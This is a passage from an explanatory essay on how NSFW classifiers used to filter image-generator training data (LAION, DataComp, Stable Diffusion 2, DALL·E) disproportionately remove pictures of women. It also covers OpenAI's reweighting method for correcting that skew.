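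At that rate the filter removed about 1,100 NSFW pictures and 86,000 harmless ones. The researchers also checked 50,000 of the 12 million pictures they kept and found one NSFW picture, which suggests that about 240 remained, although an estimate from a single find could easily be off by a factor of five. So the filter probably caught most of the NSFW pictures, but it removed roughly 75 harmless pictures for each one. This loss was acceptable because 86,000 pictures are less than 1 percent of the dataset. Most of the harmless pictures removed also showed things other than women, since Desai and colleagues had avoided forums about people and removed pictures with detectable faces. In a dataset full of people, the filter might remove many more harmless pictures of women, because pink and beige are also the colours of light skin.

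*DataComp* removed far more. Its makers set the cut-off for their retrained version of LAION's filter at 0.1, after comparing it with Google's adult rating on 40,000 web pictures:

| Cut-off | Share of pictures that the retrained filter flags | Share that Google rates as likely or very likely adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 3.5% |

At a threshold of 0.1, at least 10.9 percent of the sampled pictures were flagged by the filter but not by Google. (The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.6 percent relative to Google, which can't be right if the other two numbers are.) *DataComp* started from 16.8 billion downloaded pictures, so if the sample is representative, its filter removed at least 1.8 billion that Google wouldn't have rated as adult. Google's ratings can also be wrong, but Google would have to miss three pornographic pictures for each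 one it finds to account for the whole difference.

Other projects have since adopted the retrained filter. *SELECT* (2024), which compares ways of assembling training images, ran it on three new datasets and reported finding no toxic images.

### Two cut-offs for Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI used LAION's score to remove pornography from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, gives the cut-off as "punsafe=0.1", where punsafe is the filter's probability that a picture is unsafe. This cut-off removed even pictures that the filter rated almost 90 percent likely to be safe. For version 2.1, Stability AI raised the cut-off to 0.98, which removes only pictures that the filter rated almost certain to be unsafe.

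Version 2.1 continued training from version 2.0, however. The 2.0 base model was trained with the strict filter for 550,000 steps at low resolution and 850,000 at a higher one, and the 2.1 base model added 220,000 steps with the looser filter. About six in seven of its training steps therefore used the strict filter. The larger version of 2.1 continued with the strict filter for another 55,000 steps before switching to the looser one for 155,000, according to Microsoft Foundry's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*.

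Stability AI's reason for the change is less clear. In its announcement of 2.1, copied on the code-hosting site GitLink, the company describes the new filtering as "less restrictive" but doesn't explain why it made the change. Complaints may have contributed, since some users accused the company of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. But the new cut-off still removes the pictures that the filter scores as most pornographic, so it would do little for users who wanted pornography. The change fits better with an attempt to recover harmless pictures that the strict filter had removed.

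### Filters in use in 2026

NVIDIA's data-preparation toolkit, NeMo Curator, still downloads LAION's filter from LAION's repository, according to the documentation for *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*. Anyone who uses the filter also adopts the category that LAION built from keyword searches in 2022.

In October 2026, *Haste Makes Waste?*, a paper on making fast image generators safer, used LAION's scores to select training pictures from LAION-Pop, a subset of LAION-5B, keeping those that scored below 0.2. It calls this threshold conservative and says that more than 90 percent of the pictures were below it, so the filter may have removed almost one in ten. To test the finished generator, it counted a picture as unsafe if NudeNet found anything on a list that included exposed female breasts but not male breasts.

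Some newer datasets use several filters together. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, assembled 103.8 million pictures for training image generators. They first dropped 1.29 million that LAION had removed when it revised its own dataset for safety. They then ran three NSFW classifiers (Bumble's, Falcon and one of their own) and removed another 1.19 million pictures that at least one of the three flagged, about 1 percent of what was left.

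This rule catches pornography that one classifier misses, but it also accumulates both classifiers' false positives, as the safety checker does with its 17 phrases. Aubin and colleagues accept this trade-off. They report that the pictures just above Bumble's threshold were mostly mildly unsafe or safe, with nudity typically in sculptures and paintings, and that many of Falcon's rejects were "not clearly unsafe at all". A generator trained on their dataset therefore learns from somewhat less classical art than the web contains. Their total doesn't show how many of the removed pictures were of women and how many were of men.

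| Project | Classifier | Removes a picture if |
|---|---|---|
| RedCaps | Five-class model | Porn or hentai scores at least 0.9 |
| DataComp | LAION's filter, retrained | The score exceeds 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | LAION's filter | The score exceeds 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION's filter | The score exceeds 0.98 |
| *Haste Makes Waste?* | LAION's filter | The score is 0.2 or more |
| MONET | Three classifiers | Any of them flags it |

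*Haste Makes Waste?* notes that makers of generators usually disclose little about their training data, so these projects are among the unusually open ones.

### What OpenAI's filters did to "woman" and "man"

The best direct measurement of the effect on women and men comes from *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 OpenAI post about the company's image generator. OpenAI trained its own classifiers for sexual and violent pictures. It started with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category, then had people label pictures that the current classifier flagged, to reduce false positives, and pictures that resembled ones it tended to miss. It set the thresholds to catch as many sexual and violent pictures as possible. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

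To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on all the pictures and one on the filtered ones. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after applying both the sexual-content and violence filters. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. If the violence filter removed more men than women, which seems likely, the sexual-content filter alone caused a larger gap.

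The drop in the word counts, 14 percent for "woman" and 6 percent for "man", seems too small to explain the results of the prompt about chief executives. If both words had been equally common at first, "woman" would still make up almost 48 percent of their combined uses after filtering. Perhaps the filters removed far more women in some settings than in others, or perhaps the generator exaggerated a small imbalance, but the word counts are consistent with either explanation.

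OpenAI suggested two causes for the gap. The dataset might show women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more women. Or the classifiers might be biased because of how OpenAI built them or defined the category. The post gives no estimate of how much each cause contributed. That is the most important missing number for deciding whether to repair the classifier, but it matters less if the goal is only for the generator to draw women as often as before, because OpenAI's remedy works in either case.

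### Reweighting what remains

The remedy gives some of the remaining pictures more influence on training. OpenAI trained another small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers of each. If $p_u(x)$ and $p_f(x)$ are how common a kind of picture $x$ is in the two datasets, the ideal guess is

$$P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x) = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)}$$

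and the weight for the picture is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

A picture with an 80 percent probability of being from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so errors on it count four times as much in training.

OpenAI gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, with filters that remove half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. The filtered dataset is two thirds cats. By the formula, cats get a weight of (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75 and dogs get (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. Each remaining dog then counts twice as much as each remaining cat, which restores the balance.

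On the real data, the gap between "woman" and "man" shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. The post gives the new reductions as 1 and −1 percent, the latter being a slight increase. It lists the two words in a different order from the numbers, so it isn't entirely clear which word had the increase. The generator's output also moved closer to the unfiltered copy's on the prompts OpenAI had found to be biased.

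Weights can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. If the filter dropped every photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, $p_f(x)$ would be zero for those photographs, and the method would instead increase the influence of other pictures of women, such as portraits and office scenes. OpenAI also built its guessing classifier on CLIP and deliberately kept it simple, so that it would learn broad categories and not reproduce the filter's exact rule. The method can therefore restore the number of women better than it can restore what they are doing.

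### Looser filters, and a borrowed raciness score

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves, loosening the broad ones for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). (OpenAI writes that it "lowered the threshold", but the context makes clear that the filters removed less.) One stated aim was to reduce the model's bias against generating women, who were overrepresented in the images that the sexual-content filter removed. OpenAI names the same two possible causes as in 2022 and again doesn't separate them.

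This approach can keep the swimsuit photographs that reweighting can't recover. But it depends on the narrower filters being accurate, because a looser broad filter leaves more images for them to screen.

OpenAI also used raciness scores to correct the training labels for a classifier meant to block racy pictures generated by DALL·E 3. It had first labelled the training pictures by whether the prompt was safe, but these labels were often wrong because an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI corrected the labels with the raciness score from Microsoft's tool. It considered the tool's yes-or-no answer unreliable and chose its own threshold after people had checked 1,024 pictures.

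The cleaning lowered the new classifier's false positive rate on one test set from 16.9 to 9.6 percent and raised its detection rate on another from 83.0 to 89.8 percent. But Microsoft also sells the raciness score that rose sharply when Mauro put on a bra. A check of 1,024 pictures can yield a good threshold overall and still leave a difference between women and men in the labels. OpenAI used its finished classifier both to block pictures and to steer the generator away from them, so any such difference could affect what users see.

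### What LAION's error rates would do to women's share

No comparable before-and-after count exists for LAION's filter in these projects, but the error rates that Leu and colleagues measured allow a rough calculation. If women make up a share $w$ of the harmless pictures of people, and the filter wrongly flags a share $f_w$ of the women and $f_m$ of the men, women's share after filtering is

$$w' = \frac{w(1-f_w)}{w(1-f_w) + (1-w)(1-f_m)}$$

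Take 400,000 harmless pictures of women and 600,000 of men:

| Error rates | Women removed | Men removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's filter, Conceptual Captions | 74,120 | 3,960 | 35.3% |
| LAION's filter, MSCOCO | 20,480 | 4,800 | 38.9% |
| Five-class network, Conceptual Captions | 5,000 | 1,260 | 39.7% |

In the first row, filtering removes almost 19 women for each man, but women's share falls by less than 5 percentage points because more than four fifths of the women remain. Losing 14 percent of women and 6 percent of men, as in OpenAI's captions, would lower women's share from 40 to 37.9 percent.

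These results indicate only the rough size of the effect. Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, which is much looser than the 0.1 used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and stricter than the 0.98 used for version 2.1. A threshold of 0.1 would remove more images of both women and men, but we can't tell how the share of women would change without the removal rates at that threshold. Web datasets also differ from both collections of photographs.

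On Conceptual Captions, the filter wrongly flagged people aged 15 to 29 more than three times as often as those aged 30 to 64. Young women are therefore probably missing from the filtered data in larger numbers than the average for women suggests, and those who remain may be wearing less revealing clothes or appear in more formal settings.

### A different filter that also removes women

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, also found that filtering *DataComp*'s pictures lowers the share of women, but the filter they studied discards pictures that CLIP scores as too unlike their captions, regardless of nudity. This kind of filter removes far more pictures than an NSFW filter does. LAION's removed about 90 percent of 50 billion pictures when it assembled LAION-5B.

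Hong and colleagues took 12.8 million image-text pairs that had already passed *DataComp*'s NSFW filter and kept the 30 percent whose image and text matched best. They used Amazon's Rekognition to guess the sex of the person in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. By its guesses, women's share fell from 41.3 percent before this step to 37.9 percent after it. A second method of guessing sex gave a similar result, with 25 percent of the pictures of women passing, compared with 28 percent of the pictures of men.

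The effect also depended on age. Pictures of girls and young women under 20 passed more often than pictures of boys and young men the same age, but from 20 upwards, pictures of men passed more often. Captions that combined a word for Asian or Latin American people with a word for women passed more often than those that combined it with a word for men. Hong and colleagues connect this with the sexualisation of these women in the media. That explanation is possible, but some of the combinations were rare.

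They caution that the filter would keep more men even if it treated the sexes alike, if websites with many pictures of men happen to write better captions. The study also can't show the effect of the NSFW filter, which ran first. The 41.3 percent is women's share after that filter. Measuring its effect would require their share among the original downloads, but the public dataset contains only pairs that passed.

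The two effects can add up. If LAION's filter lowered women's share to 35.3 percent, as in the first row of the example, and the caption filter then affected women and men in the remaining data as it did in this study, the share would fall to about 32 percent.

### The case for filtering, and what still gets through

OpenAI filtered its training data mainly because a generator trained on explicit pictures learns to make them, and may do so even when the prompt is innocent. It chose strict thresholds on the grounds that developers can always train a model on more data later, but removing what it has already learned is much harder. That is a good reason to accept many false positives at first, and Stability AI's later change of threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 is consistent with it, but it is a weaker reason for never reviewing what the filter removed.

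A model that anyone can download could also be used to make sexual pictures of children, because a generator that has learned what both children and pornography look like might combine them. The Decoder quotes the conclusion behind Stability AI's filter as "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". A safety checker is a poor substitute for filtering the training data, because users can switch it off on their own computers. But filtering isn't complete protection either, since users can train the model further on NSFW pictures, as Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, pointed out to critics.

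The argument only works if the filters catch what they should, and they miss some of the worst material. Hong and colleagues recount that a 2023 investigation found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, some of which LAION's NSFW filter had not tagged. LAION then took the dataset down. Hong and colleagues also repeat what Birhane and colleagues said about LAION-400M in 2021, that a neural network can't guarantee the removal of all such images, or of intimate pictures shared without consent. Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve this, because forbidden pictures with very low scores would still pass. The investigation worked partly by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known ones, which can identify a picture regardless of its NSFW score.

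Ordinary pornography gets through as well. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites behind about 400,000 of *DataComp*'s pairs and found that 4,104 came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW. Of these, 211 had sexually explicit captions, which would amount to nearly 7 million in the full dataset of 12.8 billion. The captions show that the text filter missed explicit material. They also suggest that the image filter did, but Hong and colleagues didn't examine the pictures. *DataComp* seems to have removed over a billion pictures that Google wouldn't call adult while keeping millions of pairs with explicit text.

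An image filter can also work perfectly and still leave harmful captions in the data. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and scored them with a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. Fewer than 1 percent counted as hateful, with a somewhat higher rate in the larger dataset. When they removed image-caption pairs based on the image's NSFW score, traces of such language remained even with a strict cut-off. This is expected because LAION's filter scores only the image, but a generator trained on the pairs learns from the captions too.

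Filtering captions separately also causes mistakes. Desai and colleagues used a list of forbidden words to remove about 24,000 RedCaps pairs, and acknowledged that such a list can also silence groups that have reclaimed a slur. *DataComp* instead used a language model, which performed poorly on innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English. Some NSFW captions passed even its strict threshold, and a stricter one produced many more false positives.
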